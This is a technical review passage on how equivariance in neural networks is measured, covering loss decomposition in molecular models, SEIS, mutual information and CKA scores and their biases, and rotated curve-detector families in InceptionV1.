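### Equivariance error as a share of the loss

None of these scores measures how much an equivariance error harms a network's predictions. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* by calculating the percentage of the loss that comes from imperfect equivariance. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, here the mean squared difference between predictions and correct values.

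As with the Lie derivative, they rotate the input, compute the prediction and rotate the result back. Let z_g be the prediction obtained in this way with rotation g, y the correct value and μ the average of z_g over all rotations. The average μ is exactly equivariant, whatever the network. For a single number, the loss then separates into two parts:

mean of (z_g − y)² = (μ − y)² + mean of (z_g − μ)².

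The middle term of the expanded square, 2(z_g − μ)(μ − y), averages to zero because the deviations z_g − μ do. This leaves (μ − y)², which is the error of the averaged prediction, and the average of (z_g − μ)², which is the equivariance error. For a vector, each part is the sum over its entries.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and the predictions at four rotations, after rotating back, are 11, 13, 12 and 12. Their squared errors are 1, 9, 4 and 4, with a mean of 4.5. The average prediction is 12, which has a squared error of 4. The remaining 0.5 is equivariance error, or 11% of the loss. For other convex losses, such as the one commonly used to train classifiers, Shen and colleagues define the equivariance part as the total loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction.

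The method assumes that the task itself is equivariant and that the loss treats all orientations alike. It was applied to three molecular models whose designs are not fully equivariant. EScAIP predicts forces on atoms, Proteína generates protein structures, and VoxMol removes noise from three-dimensional grids representing molecules. Five to ten random rotations were enough for a stable estimate.

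| Model | Low point, after 1,000–10,000 training steps | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | 0.1% | Rises to 0.3% in the standard setting before falling again |
| VoxMol | About 2%, from 80% at the start | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |
| Proteína | 2% or less | Up to about 6% after a million steps, depending on the noise level |

The early fall in equivariance error came after a similar number of steps for different model sizes and amounts of training data. EScAIP's error reached its low point a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data when trained on 950,000 molecules, and during the fourth pass when trained on 500. EScAIP had an advantage because its internal features do not change when the molecule rotates, and only its final layer can break equivariance. The other two models do not have this property built in, but their equivariance error fell about as quickly.

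In VoxMol, the equivariance error's share of the loss increased later in training because the error levelled off or fell slowly while the rest of the loss kept falling, not because the models became worse at handling rotations. In the example above, if the first part fell from 4 to 1 and the second stayed at 0.5, the share would rise from 11% to 33%. In EScAIP models trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, however, the equivariance error itself increased late in training.

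Shen and colleagues attribute the rapid early learning to an easier optimisation problem. They compared the two parts of the loss by condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. Training is usually slower when this ratio is high. After 500 steps, it was about 1,000 times lower for the equivariance part than for the other part in EScAIP, 100 times lower in Proteína and 10 times lower in VoxMol. The lower ratios support their explanation, but the three models learned at similar speeds even though the size of the difference varied widely. Shen and colleagues also calculated the ratios from only a small subset of each model's weights.

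The percentage equals the reduction in loss from averaging the network's predictions over all rotations. It does not show how well a network with built-in equivariance would perform after training, since such a network might learn the rest of the task better or worse. Equivariant designs for three-dimensional rotations can be 10 to 100 times slower to run. When equivariance error makes up only a few per cent of the loss, an ordinary network may therefore reach a lower loss in the same computing time.

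## Can equivariance be tested without specifying or fitting a map?

If a layer is equivariant to rotation, its responses to the original images and its responses to the rotated images determine each other, whatever form M_g takes. One can test for this without knowing M_g by measuring how much the two sets of responses have in common.

Two proposals from 2026 test equivariance without specifying or fitting a map. In *SEIS* (subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores), Lin, Farrahi and Cai correlate patterns of positions. Schlesinger and colleagues use mutual information for small discrete problems. For real layers, they compare the similarities between images before and after the transformation.

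### Correlating patterns of positions

SEIS arranges a layer's responses in a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel of each image. A layer with 8 × 8 positions and 64 channels, tested on 100 images, gives a matrix A with 64 rows and 6,400 columns. The transformed images give a second matrix, A′, of the same size.

The next step reduces each matrix to its main patterns of positions, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds a weighted sum of the rows of each reduced matrix, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

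For the i-th pair, let w_i and v_i be the two lists of weights, p_i and q_i the two weighted sums, and ρ_i their correlation. With r pairs, the scores are

S_equiv = (1/r) Σ_i |cos(p_i, q_i)|

S_inv = (1/r) Σ_i ρ_i |cos(w_i, v_i)|.

The sums are centred, so the cosine in the first formula equals the correlation. If two pairs have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, S_equiv is 0.7. If the cosines between their weights are 0.2 and 0.4, S_inv is (0.18 + 0.20)/2 = 0.19. The invariance score cannot exceed the equivariance score.

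For example, without the reduction step, if an image shifts one place to the right, the second position's responses before the shift match the third position's responses after it, so their correlation is 1. But the cosine between w and v is 0, because w selects the second position and v selects the third. Together, these values show that the layer has kept the information but moved it to a different position.

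SEIS does not produce a map, but it estimates weights from the data, as fitting a map does. Some correlation also arises by chance. For two matrices of independent random numbers with 64 rows and 6,400 columns, the average squared canonical correlation is about 64/6,400 = 0.01, which corresponds to correlations of around 0.1.

### Whether the directions share a basis

The printed formula for S_inv has a problem because the first entries of w_i and v_i can refer to different positions. The entries of both vectors are weights on the main patterns of positions, which SEIS finds separately for the original and transformed responses.

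S_inv can be 1 even when the transformation moves every response. Suppose a layer has two positions, and over four columns the first responds with 4, −4, 4, −4 and the second with 1, 1, −1, −1. The transformation swaps the two positions. The strongest pattern is at the first position before the swap and at the second after it, so both reduced matrices have the rows 4, −4, 4, −4 and 1, 1, −1, −1. CCA therefore finds the same weights for both, and S_inv is 1.

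The same thing can happen with any exact rearrangement of positions, such as a quarter turn of a square grid. The sign of each pattern is also arbitrary, so different software could return different values for the same data. If the two reductions keep different numbers of patterns, the lists of weights have different lengths and their cosine is undefined. Converting both lists back into weights on positions before comparing them would solve these problems.

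Lin and colleagues report that S_inv fell sharply when they shifted or rotated responses, as it should. Their code may include the missing conversion, or the changes in the patterns themselves may have caused the fall. S_equiv doesn't have this problem, because correlations between the weighted sums are the same in any basis, so the invariance figures that follow are less certain than the equivariance figures.

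### Results with SEIS

Lin and colleagues validated the scores on one convolutional layer's responses to handwritten digits. They transformed the responses directly instead of transforming the images and rerunning the network. They tried shifts, rescaling, rotations by any angle and a combination of all three. Both scores were close to 1 without a transformation and near zero for random data. S_equiv stayed above 0.85 under every transformation. These transformations moved responses only between positions, so the validation did not test how the score behaves when a transformation also moves responses between channels.

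They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on small photographs in 100 classes. The test combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image width and rescaling by up to 10%. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. S_equiv was about 0.9 in the early layers and fell with depth, while S_inv rose from about 0.1 to 0.3. Larger networks of the same type showed the same trends.

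Part of the rise in S_inv may come from the coarser grid in deep layers. A shift of 5% moves a 32-pixel image by 1.6 pixels. If the last stage has 4 × 4 positions, as in the usual version of ResNet-18 for such images, each position spans 8 pixels, five times the shift.

Training with augmentation from the same range of transformations raised S_equiv in the deep layers from a little over 0.4 to about 0.6, and S_inv from about 0.3 to 0.4. Both scores can rise together because S_equiv measures how much information is preserved, and an invariant response preserves information just as well as one that changes under the transformation.

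The training task also affects the scores. In networks that share their early layers between classifying an image and labelling each of its pixels, the last shared layer scored higher (0.54 for equivariance and 0.22 for invariance) than in networks trained on either task alone. Networks trained only to classify scored lowest on both. Lin and colleagues attribute this to averaging each channel over all positions before the final decision, since training then does not penalise a response in the wrong place.

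For a comparison of architectures, they used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Network | Equivariance score from first to last layer | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | Falls from 0.94 to 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the output |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.44, then about 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
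| Mixer-B/16 | Rises from 0.36 to about 0.60 | Rises from 0.03 to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

The low starting scores of the last two networks may partly reflect their patches, which are 16 pixels wide. On images 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the largest shift in the test is 11 pixels, less than the width of a patch. Much of a shift's effect is therefore to change the content of each patch, which alters the mixture of channels there. SEIS searches for the same channel at other positions, so it can miss this change.

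Vision transformers receive a code for the position of each patch. When Lin and colleagues removed this code, shuffled it or replaced it with noise, the average equivariance score fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. They did not retrain the network, so some of the fall may come from general damage to a network that had learned to rely on the code.

### Mutual information for discrete responses

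Schlesinger and colleagues start from the requirement that each set of responses must determine the other. For responses with a limited number of possible values, information theory can express it exactly. The entropy of a response X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which measures in bits how uncertain the response is before one observes it. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one response from learning the other. Normalised mutual information compares it with the two entropies:

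NMI = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

It is 0 if the responses are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Among the four curve detectors from the first section, the 0° unit responds to curves at the four orientations with 1.0, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.2. If the four orientations are equally common, the entropy of its response is 1.5 bits, while the joint entropy of all four units' responses is 2 bits.

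| Responses | Rotation | Entropy | Mutual information | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° unit alone | 90° | 1.5 bits | 1.0 bit | 0.67 |
| 0° unit alone | 180° | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 |
| All four units | 90° | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

The single unit fails for the quarter turn because a response of 0.2 can become either 0.0 or 1.0. It passes for the half turn, which swaps 1.0 and 0.0 and leaves 0.2 unchanged. No straight line maps all three responses correctly, so an affine fit would have an error, but NMI depends only on which responses before the turn are paired with which responses after it.

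### The Laplacian and Sobel filters

Schlesinger and colleagues tested the idea on two standard image filters. The Laplacian compares a pixel with its neighbours in all four directions, so a quarter turn leaves the filter unchanged. Sobel-X subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right and so responds to vertical edges. Its weights are

−1, 0, 1
−2, 0, 2
−1, 0, 1.

A patch that is 1 in the right-hand column and 0 elsewhere gives a response of 4. After a half turn, the column of 1s is on the left and the response is −4. Every response changes sign, so M_g for a half turn multiplies each response by −1 and moves it to its new position.

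No such rule M_g exists for a quarter turn, because it would have to map 0 to more than one value. A uniform patch gives a response of 0 before and after the turn. A patch with one bright row at the top or bottom also gives 0 before the turn, but the turn makes the row a column and the response becomes 4 or −4.

The test used all 65,536 images of 4 × 4 pixels in which each pixel is −1 or 1. The researchers filtered every image and its rotated copies, reduced each output to two values, and added up the values in each quarter of the image. This coarse summary rotates with the image, so it does not interfere with the test. The NMI scores were as follows:

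| Rotation | Laplacian | Sobel-X |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.000 | 0.195 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 1.000 | 0.195 |

For Sobel-X at 90 degrees, the two responses share 1.27 of their 6.49 bits. At 180 degrees, the response changes sign, so a measure based on the assumption that it only rotates with the image would give a large error. NMI detects the equivariance without the sign change being specified.

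The coarse summary is essential. For the Laplacian, it leaves 486 distinct responses, and the true pairs share 7.32 bits while randomly shuffled pairs share only 0.82. Without the summary, there are 45,707 distinct responses, and shuffled pairs share 14.4 bits. If no filter is applied, every image has a unique response, so any pairing of the images is one-to-one. True and shuffled pairs both share all 16 bits, so the test is uninformative.

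Real layers are close to this extreme. Their responses are long lists of real numbers, and two different photographs almost never give exactly the same list. NMI on a sample of photographs would therefore be 1 for nearly any layer that isn't constant.

### Comparing similarities between images

For real layers, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), an existing measure of how similarly two networks or layers represent a set of images. They use it to compare one layer's responses to the images before and after the transformation.

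First, subtract the average response from every response. Let K_ij be the dot product of the resulting vectors for images i and j, which is large when the layer responds to the two images in a similar way. Let K′_ij be the same quantity for the transformed images. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables of similarities:

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij K′_ij²).

If M_g is orthogonal, it only rotates or reflects the response vectors, so every dot product stays the same. The two tables are then equal and CKA is 1. Permutations of units are orthogonal, so CKA is also 1 when the detectors in a family exchange responses or when channel maps rotate with the image.

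For example, suppose a two-unit layer responds to four images with (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If mirroring the images swaps the two units' responses, CKA is 1. If mirroring turns (a, b) into (2b, a/2) instead, similarities within the first two images shrink to a quarter and those within the last two grow fourfold, so CKA falls to 0.75, even though a linear map still predicts the new responses exactly.

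Schlesinger and colleagues argue that requiring M_g to be orthogonal is a mild restriction, because for rotations any linear M_g becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of coordinates. In the example, halving the first response everywhere is such a change, and it turns the map into a plain swap. But CKA uses the network's own coordinates, and ordinary training doesn't favor coordinates in which M_g is orthogonal. The argument is stronger for steerable networks, whose designers can choose orthogonal maps.

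Unequal numbers of detectors cause the same difficulty. Suppose a layer has ten identical detectors for vertical edges and only one for horizontal edges. Images with vertical edges dominate the table of similarities before a quarter turn, but the images that originally had horizontal edges dominate it afterward. If both kinds of image are equally common and equally strong, CKA is 20/101, or about 0.2, even though an exact linear map relates the two representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that duplicating features can bring linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero even when two representations align exactly.

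### What a score of 1 leaves open

Both tests are better at ruling out equivariance than at confirming it. If M_g is reversible, each response determines its partner and NMI must be 1, so a lower value rules out equivariance. A CKA below 1 rules out only equivariance with an orthogonal M_g. Neither conclusion applies to a change such as blurring, where M_g may merge different responses.

A score of 1 is weaker evidence. If NMI is 1 over every possible input, the construction of Shakerinava and colleagues shows that some M_g exists, but it may be an arbitrary lookup table, since any lossless scrambling of the pixels would also score 1. On a sample of inputs, NMI can be 1 simply because no two images happened to share a response.

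CKA is a stricter test, because the similarities have to match, but it also covers only the images tested. For example, a layer's responses to a photograph might be twice as large when the photograph lies on its side as when it is upright or upside down. CKA between the responses to a set of upright photographs and the responses to the same photographs after any number of quarter turns is then 1, because CKA ignores overall scale. But no linear M_g can represent a quarter turn for this layer. It would have to double the responses to upright photographs, so four quarter turns would multiply them by 16, even though the photographs are upright again.

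An invariant layer also scores 1 on both tests. Its responses to x and gx are identical, so each determines the other and the similarities stay the same. CKA therefore cannot distinguish invariance from equivariance that changes the responses. The distance between f(gx) and f(x), normalised as Kvinge and colleagues do, can distinguish them. If CKA is near 1 and this distance is large, the responses have changed but the similarities between them are mostly preserved.

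A high CKA score also does not show that training produced the equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues found that CKA between raw pixels and their rotated versions was exactly 1 for quarter turns.

### Chance scores and other biases of CKA

The standard version of CKA can be high for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random numbers. When both sets of responses have P units and N images, it reduces to

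CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With 64 images and 10 units, this is 0.13. With 10,000 units it is 0.99, so a layer of ordinary size would seem almost perfectly equivariant even if its responses were pure noise. This happens because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so each image is similar only to itself. Both tables then look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

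Murphy and colleagues found the same problem with brain recordings. When they shuffled which recording belonged to which image, standard CKA between the recordings and an image network's layers hardly changed. A debiased version, which removes the contribution of each image's similarity to itself, gave about zero for shuffled and random data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a case in language models where adding noise or shuffling even raised the standard score. Schlesinger and colleagues say they use an unbiased estimator throughout.

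The bias also distorts comparisons between layers. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the standard CKA score of randomly paired inputs grows with a layer's effective dimension (roughly the number of independent directions in which its responses vary), whereas debiased CKA has a baseline of zero for every layer. Standard CKA could therefore rise with depth because effective dimension rises.

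A shuffled-pair baseline reveals such problems for any measure, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much chance scores vary. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a rescaled score that is 0 up to a high percentile of the shuffled scores and 1 at the measure's maximum. For example, if the observed score is 0.70, that percentile is 0.60 and the maximum is 1, a linear rescaling gives (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25.

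For SEIS, the shuffling must account for the channels. Each column is one channel of one image, and some channels are more active than others for almost any image, so pairing the wrong images but the right channels can leave some correlation. In a test by Schlesinger and colleagues, unrelated images scored 0.14 for equivariance and 0.08 for invariance.

Debiasing and baselines do not fix CKA's other weaknesses. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA gives extra weight to the directions in which responses vary most, because it squares their contributions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, a transformation could scramble the second completely and CKA would still be about 0.9999. A researcher using CKA could therefore fail to notice the loss of a weak signal, such as the orientation of a small part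 of an object.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong irrelevant noise lowers CKA between representations that are otherwise identical. Recording only some of a layer's units can also lower it. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular estimator that corrects only for the limited number of inputs can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations. Missing units are a bigger problem for brain recordings than for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit.

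*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) analyses how a large class of simple changes to the responses affect CKA. Murphy and colleagues describe one of these changes as moving the responses to a subset of the inputs as a group. A few outlying images can then strongly influence the score.

### The measures compared

Schlesinger and colleagues compared several measures on networks whose equivariance they knew in advance. One test used point clouds, which are sets of points in the plane, and rotations by any angle. The measures included the Lie-derivative error of Gruver and colleagues, which records how fast an error starts to grow as the rotation increases from zero, and LieGG, a 2022 method that uses a network's gradients to find small input changes that leave its output the same. Lower values mean more equivariance:

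| Network | Lie-derivative error | LieGG | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.370 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.641 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative error ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The equivariant network ranked last because the measure assumed the wrong M_g. The researchers normalised the measure by dividing by the size of the output, which favoured the untrained network. That network's output was not small, but it hardly depended on the input, with gradients more than 700 times smaller than those of the other networks, so rotation changed it very little.

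This result counts against the usual choice of M_g and this normalisation more than against the Lie derivative. The equivariant network's error would be zero with the correct M_g, but CKA is meant for cases where that map is unknown.

Schlesinger and colleagues found a similar result in steerable image networks, which they built to be equivariant to different numbers of rotations and measured at every half degree. The CKA error fell to zero at the angles each network was built for. Between those angles, it rose to 0.04 for a network built for 16 rotations and to 0.51 for one with no built-in rotation. The Lie-derivative error did not identify any of the networks as equivariant.

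LieGG ranked the point-cloud networks correctly, but it assumes that the output should be invariant. Its error was 0.0002 for an output of 64 invariant responses and 0.437 for an output of 128 responses that rotated with the input, although the second output was exactly equivariant and had a CKA error of zero.

SEIS correctly scored information as moved when the researchers only rotated the grid of positions, but scored it as destroyed when they applied a steerable network's true M_g, which also mixes channels. This happens because its matrices pair each channel's column before the transformation with the same channel's column afterwards, so a response that has moved to another channel ends up in the wrong column. Ordinary networks with families of rotated detectors should be affected too. SEIS also needs a grid of positions, which point clouds and pooled responses lack.

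When the Laplacian's outputs were relabelled at random, with each distinct output replaced by another, CKA fell close to its shuffled baseline. The relabelling loses no information, and NMI stayed at 1. SVCCA, an older measure that also keeps the main directions and then applies CCA, scored 0.26 on this test, but it scored 1 on a linear map that stretched some directions much more than others, where CKA failed. The failure on random relabelling is arguably harmless for someone interpreting a network, since a useful definition of equivariance excludes maps that are just lookup tables.

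In the test with squared responses, where fitted linear maps had errors near 0.7, linear CKA was 0.74 for the equivariant Laplacian and 0.007 for Sobel-X. Schlesinger and colleagues emphasise that the first value is 104 times the second, compared with ratios of 1.6 and 2.0 for the two kinds of fitted map. These ratios are not comparable, because the first is a ratio of similarities, one of them close to zero, and the others are ratios of errors. Subtracting each CKA value from 1 converts it to an error and gives 0.26 and 0.99, a ratio of 3.8. CKA still separates the filters better than the fitted maps do, but by much less. Like the fitted maps, it also gives an exactly equivariant representation a score well short of perfect.

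The most serious failure for image networks concerns aliasing, the loss of detail on a coarse grid. The researchers rotated images by 114.6 degrees, passed them through a steerable network and then kept only some of the positions in its output. Using the network's known M_g, they could measure the true equivariance error:

| Output of the network | Equivariance error | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
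| Some positions dropped | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then some positions dropped | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Dropping positions raised the error by 62%, and blurring beforehand removed most of the increase. CKA barely changed as the error rose, staying at about 0.999 throughout. It was responding to real structure, since shuffled pairs scored about 0.07 or less, but aliasing changes every response a little and leaves the similarities between images almost intact. CKA is therefore unsuited to Gruver and colleagues' question of which layers cause aliasing.

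### CKA in networks trained with augmentation

Schlesinger and colleagues also applied CKA to networks without built-in rotation equivariance. The tasks were image recognition, colouring greyscale images, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress on both grids and sets of points. They trained ten copies of each network with and without rotated training data. Adding rotated data raised CKA in the final layer on most tasks but not on colouring, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

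The interpretation of this result depends on the task. In image recognition, rotated images should receive the same label, so a higher CKA in the final layer may simply reflect greater invariance. In fluid-flow prediction, the correct output rotates with the scene, and an invariant output would be wrong. A higher CKA in an accurate network is then better evidence that its responses change with the input in an orderly way.

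## How do families of rotated detectors arise, and how are they tested?

CKA and the other layer-wide scores can show that responses before and after a rotation are related, but not what individual channels detect. Olah and colleagues inspected the channels of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and found that many detect transformed copies of the same pattern. Convolution copies each detector to every position, but nothing in the design provides rotated, recoloured or mirrored copies, and training rewards only the correct category. The researchers found some families of such channels in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

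### The families in InceptionV1

| Transformation | Patterns with transformed copies | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, edges, changes of texture | Mostly early layers |
| Rescaling | Circles | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Change of hue | A spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Horizontal mirroring | Dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a human beside an animal | Mostly middle layers |

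The number of distinct rotated detectors in a family depends on the symmetry of the pattern they detect. A curve looks the same again only after a full turn, a line after half a turn, and some hatched textures after a quarter turn. With one detector every 30 degrees, a complete family would have twelve members for curves, six for lines and three for hatching.

Colour contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation. Each responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as turning the pattern by 180 degrees, so a family with eight hues and eight orientations has 32 distinct members instead of 64.

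Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs are frequent. The orientations found in photographs may explain this. Short curves and edges occur at every angle, but dogs' heads are rarely upside down, though they face left about as often as right. A detector for an upside-down head would do little to reduce the training loss. Olah and colleagues describe the families but do not test this explanation. Testing it would require training the same network on photographs with a different mix of orientations.

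### Ten curve detectors as an equivariant set

The best-studied family consists of ten channels in mixed3b, usually counted as the fifth layer of InceptionV1. At any position in the image, these channels give a list of ten responses. Olah and colleagues let g be a rotation of the image around that position by a tenth of a turn. M_g then reorders the list so that each response passes to the next detector, as in the family of four curve detectors.

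This rule would hold exactly only if the ten preferred orientations were 36 degrees apart and all ten detectors responded to orientation in the same way. Suppose each detector's response is 1 at its preferred orientation and falls steadily to 0 at 45 degrees away. The table shows four neighbouring detectors and what happens if the third is misplaced or missing.

| Preferred orientations | Responses to a curve at 36° | Responses to a curve at 72° |
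|---|---|---|
| 0°, 36°, 72°, 108° | 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.2, 1, 0.2 |
| 0°, 36°, 60°, 108° | 0.2, 1, 0.47, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.73, 0.2 |
| 0°, 36°, none, 108° | 0.2, 1, none, 0 | 0, 0.2, none, 0.2 |

In the first row, turning the curve moves every response one place to the right. In the second, no reordering can turn 0.47 into 0.2 or 1 into 0.73. Some other map may still work, because the responses determine the orientation. If there were a gap of more than 90 degrees, no detector would respond to the curves in the middle of it, so those curves would all give the same list of zeros. A further rotation would make their responses differ, so no M_g could exist.

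*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) shows that the orientations preferred by the family's ten channels are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other channels partly fill these gaps. These are called double curve detectors because each responds to curves at two very different orientations. A double detector's response alone does not show which of the two orientations is present, so distinguishing them requires the rest of the family.

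Olah and colleagues also include families whose transformations do not form a group or do not correspond to a simple change to the image. For example, among detectors for circles of different sizes, the largest has no larger copy, and the copies usually lie in different layers, so no map on one layer's responses can exchange them. Other pairs of channels detect short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog's head, or human and dog versions of one feature. In a network trained on photographs of places, some channels differ in camera perspective. Most photographs have no snout to lengthen, so f(gx) is undefined for most inputs. Olah and colleagues regard these cases as essentially the same phenomenon. That may be true for the purpose of understanding the network, but the measures of equivariance described so far can't be applied to these cases until a researcher chooses a change to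 the image.

### Labelled images for one detector

Cammarata and colleagues wanted to show that the ten channels detect a wide variety of curves, have no important second function and together cover all orientations. They studied channel 379 most closely because some tests required manual work.

This channel is active on 11% of the cases in the dataset. To see what activates it, the researchers divided its range of pre-ReLU responses into bins of 100 and sampled the same number of images from each. Without seeing the responses, one researcher then labeled more than 800 images as showing a curve at the detector's orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, or no curve. The labels separated well by response. Clear curves produced the strongest responses, curves that were too flat or slightly off-orientation produced weak ones, and curves more than 45 degrees off produced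 the most negative values.

Clear curves are rare, however, so most of the detector's activity is weak. Cammarata and colleagues argue that counting images understates the strong responses, so they weight each response by its size. For example, responses of 1,000 to 0.1% of images add as much to a channel's average as responses of 10 to 10% of images. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's average response.

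They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the detector by mistake. To check, they traced responses back to the previous layer. Before ReLU, a response in mixed3b is a weighted sum of responses in mixed3a, so each input's contribution is exactly its response times its weight. Images generated to represent these contributions showed faint curves in many photographs that the labeller had marked as having none. This also addresses the concern that the detector responds to clocks rather than curves. Clocks are common among the strongest activators, but the contributions come from their curved outline. However, the labeller reported that afterimages from looking at so many curves made faint ones hard to judge, and interpreting the generated images also requires judgement. The 55% is the firmer result, but it covers only one channel and one person's labels.

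### Rotated photographs and tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a detector's response against a property of the stimulus, here orientation. To test the family, the researchers took photographs that strongly activate one curve detector, rotated them through the full circle and recorded how all the detectors responded. Each detector's tuning curve was roughly bell-shaped and centered on its preferred orientation. As one detector stopped responding, another started, and together they covered all orientations.

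This is the most direct test of equivariance in the set, because it uses natural images and follows every member through the same rotations. The detectors' bumps are similar and follow one another, which is evidence for a shared rule. A single detector's bump would show only that the detector is selective for orientation. The pattern is visible in the plots, and an equivariance error with the cyclic shift as M_g would quantify it. Because the spacing is uneven, some error would remain even if all the bumps had the same shape.

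### Synthetic curves and angles

Photographs are not labelled with the orientation or radius of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves and varied both. Some drawings activated a detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The orientation and radius that produced the strongest response agreed with those in images generated to maximise the detector's response. Using further drawings, they confirmed that colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

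A detector responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter, so its active region is roughly a triangle on a chart of orientation against curvature. A tight curve contains many orientations, and a complete circle contains all of them. An almost straight line has only one, so it must be closely aligned with the detector to produce any response. The width of a tuning curve therefore depends on the radius of the test curves, and two detectors can be compared fairly only at the same radius.

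The charts also contain thin streaks where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature changes the response by several standard deviations. The bell shape therefore describes the detectors' responses to large rotations but not very small ones. Gruver and colleagues' Lie derivative measures the effect of infinitesimal changes, so it could give such a detector a poor score even if its tuning is regular at larger scales.

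To test whether the detectors respond to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers replaced the curves with two straight lines meeting at a corner. A detector responded whenever one of the lines was tangent to its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle looked most like that curve. The response increased step by step as the corner was rounded off. This suggests that the detectors respond to curves, and more weakly to parts of curves. Short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the marks around a clock face, also increase the response. Cammarata and colleagues call this preference combing, and it remains unexplained. Curve detectors in other networks have it too.

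The same tests reveal differences between curve detectors in neighbouring layers. Detectors in the two layers before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while those in mixed3b do not. In the layer after mixed3b, one apparent curve detector responds at two additional orientations, and photographs show that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Its tuning curve alone would have made it look like a poor curve detector.

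### How rotated weights create orientation

Families of rotated detectors depend on regularities in the weights. In the simplest case, oriented detectors combine inputs that have no orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of detectors, each responding where fine texture changes to coarse texture in a particular direction. It shows that these detectors combine two groups of earlier channels, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and that each detector's weights are a rotated version of the others'.

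In a simplified version, each detector takes input from the left, top, right and bottom of a patch. The detector for fine texture on the left has positive weights for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, and negative weights for coarse texture on the left and fine texture on the right. Rotating these weights gives the other three detectors.

For example, if a patch has fine texture in its left half and coarse texture in its right half, the fine-texture channel responds with 1 on the left, 0 on the right, and 0.5 at the top and bottom, where the halves meet. The coarse-texture channel responds with 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. The left detector's total is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. The top and bottom detectors each total 0 because their terms cancel, and the right detector's total is −2, which ReLU changes to 0. If the patch turns clockwise by 90 degrees, the response of 2 moves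 to the top detector. The detectors exchange responses because they share one pattern of weights and turning the patch only moves the input responses.

### How the same pattern removes orientation

The reverse circuit combines the members of an oriented family into one unoriented detector. Olah and colleagues describe its weights as the transpose of those in the first circuit, where one unoriented channel connects to many oriented ones through rotated weights. Transposing the weights swaps inputs and outputs.

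A circle detector receives input from the curve detector for the top of a circle at the top of its patch, from the one for the right-hand side at the right, and so on. Suppose there are four such inputs, each with weight 1 and a response of 1 to its own arc. A full circle then gives 4. A single arc gives 1, both before and after a quarter turn, because another curve detector with the same weight responds instead. If one weight were 0.5, the response to the arc would vary between 1 and 0.5 as it turned. The invariance therefore depends on equal weights and, for rotations between quarter turns, on how smoothly one curve detector takes over from the next.

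The network uses this arrangement at several sizes. Detectors for small curves form a small circle detector in one layer, and detectors for large curves form a large circle detector in a later layer, so the circuit itself is an example of equivariance to scale. Changing the arrangement of the inputs changes the shape detected. Early line detectors form a circle detector when their lines run around the centre, and a detector for diverging lines when their lines point away from it.

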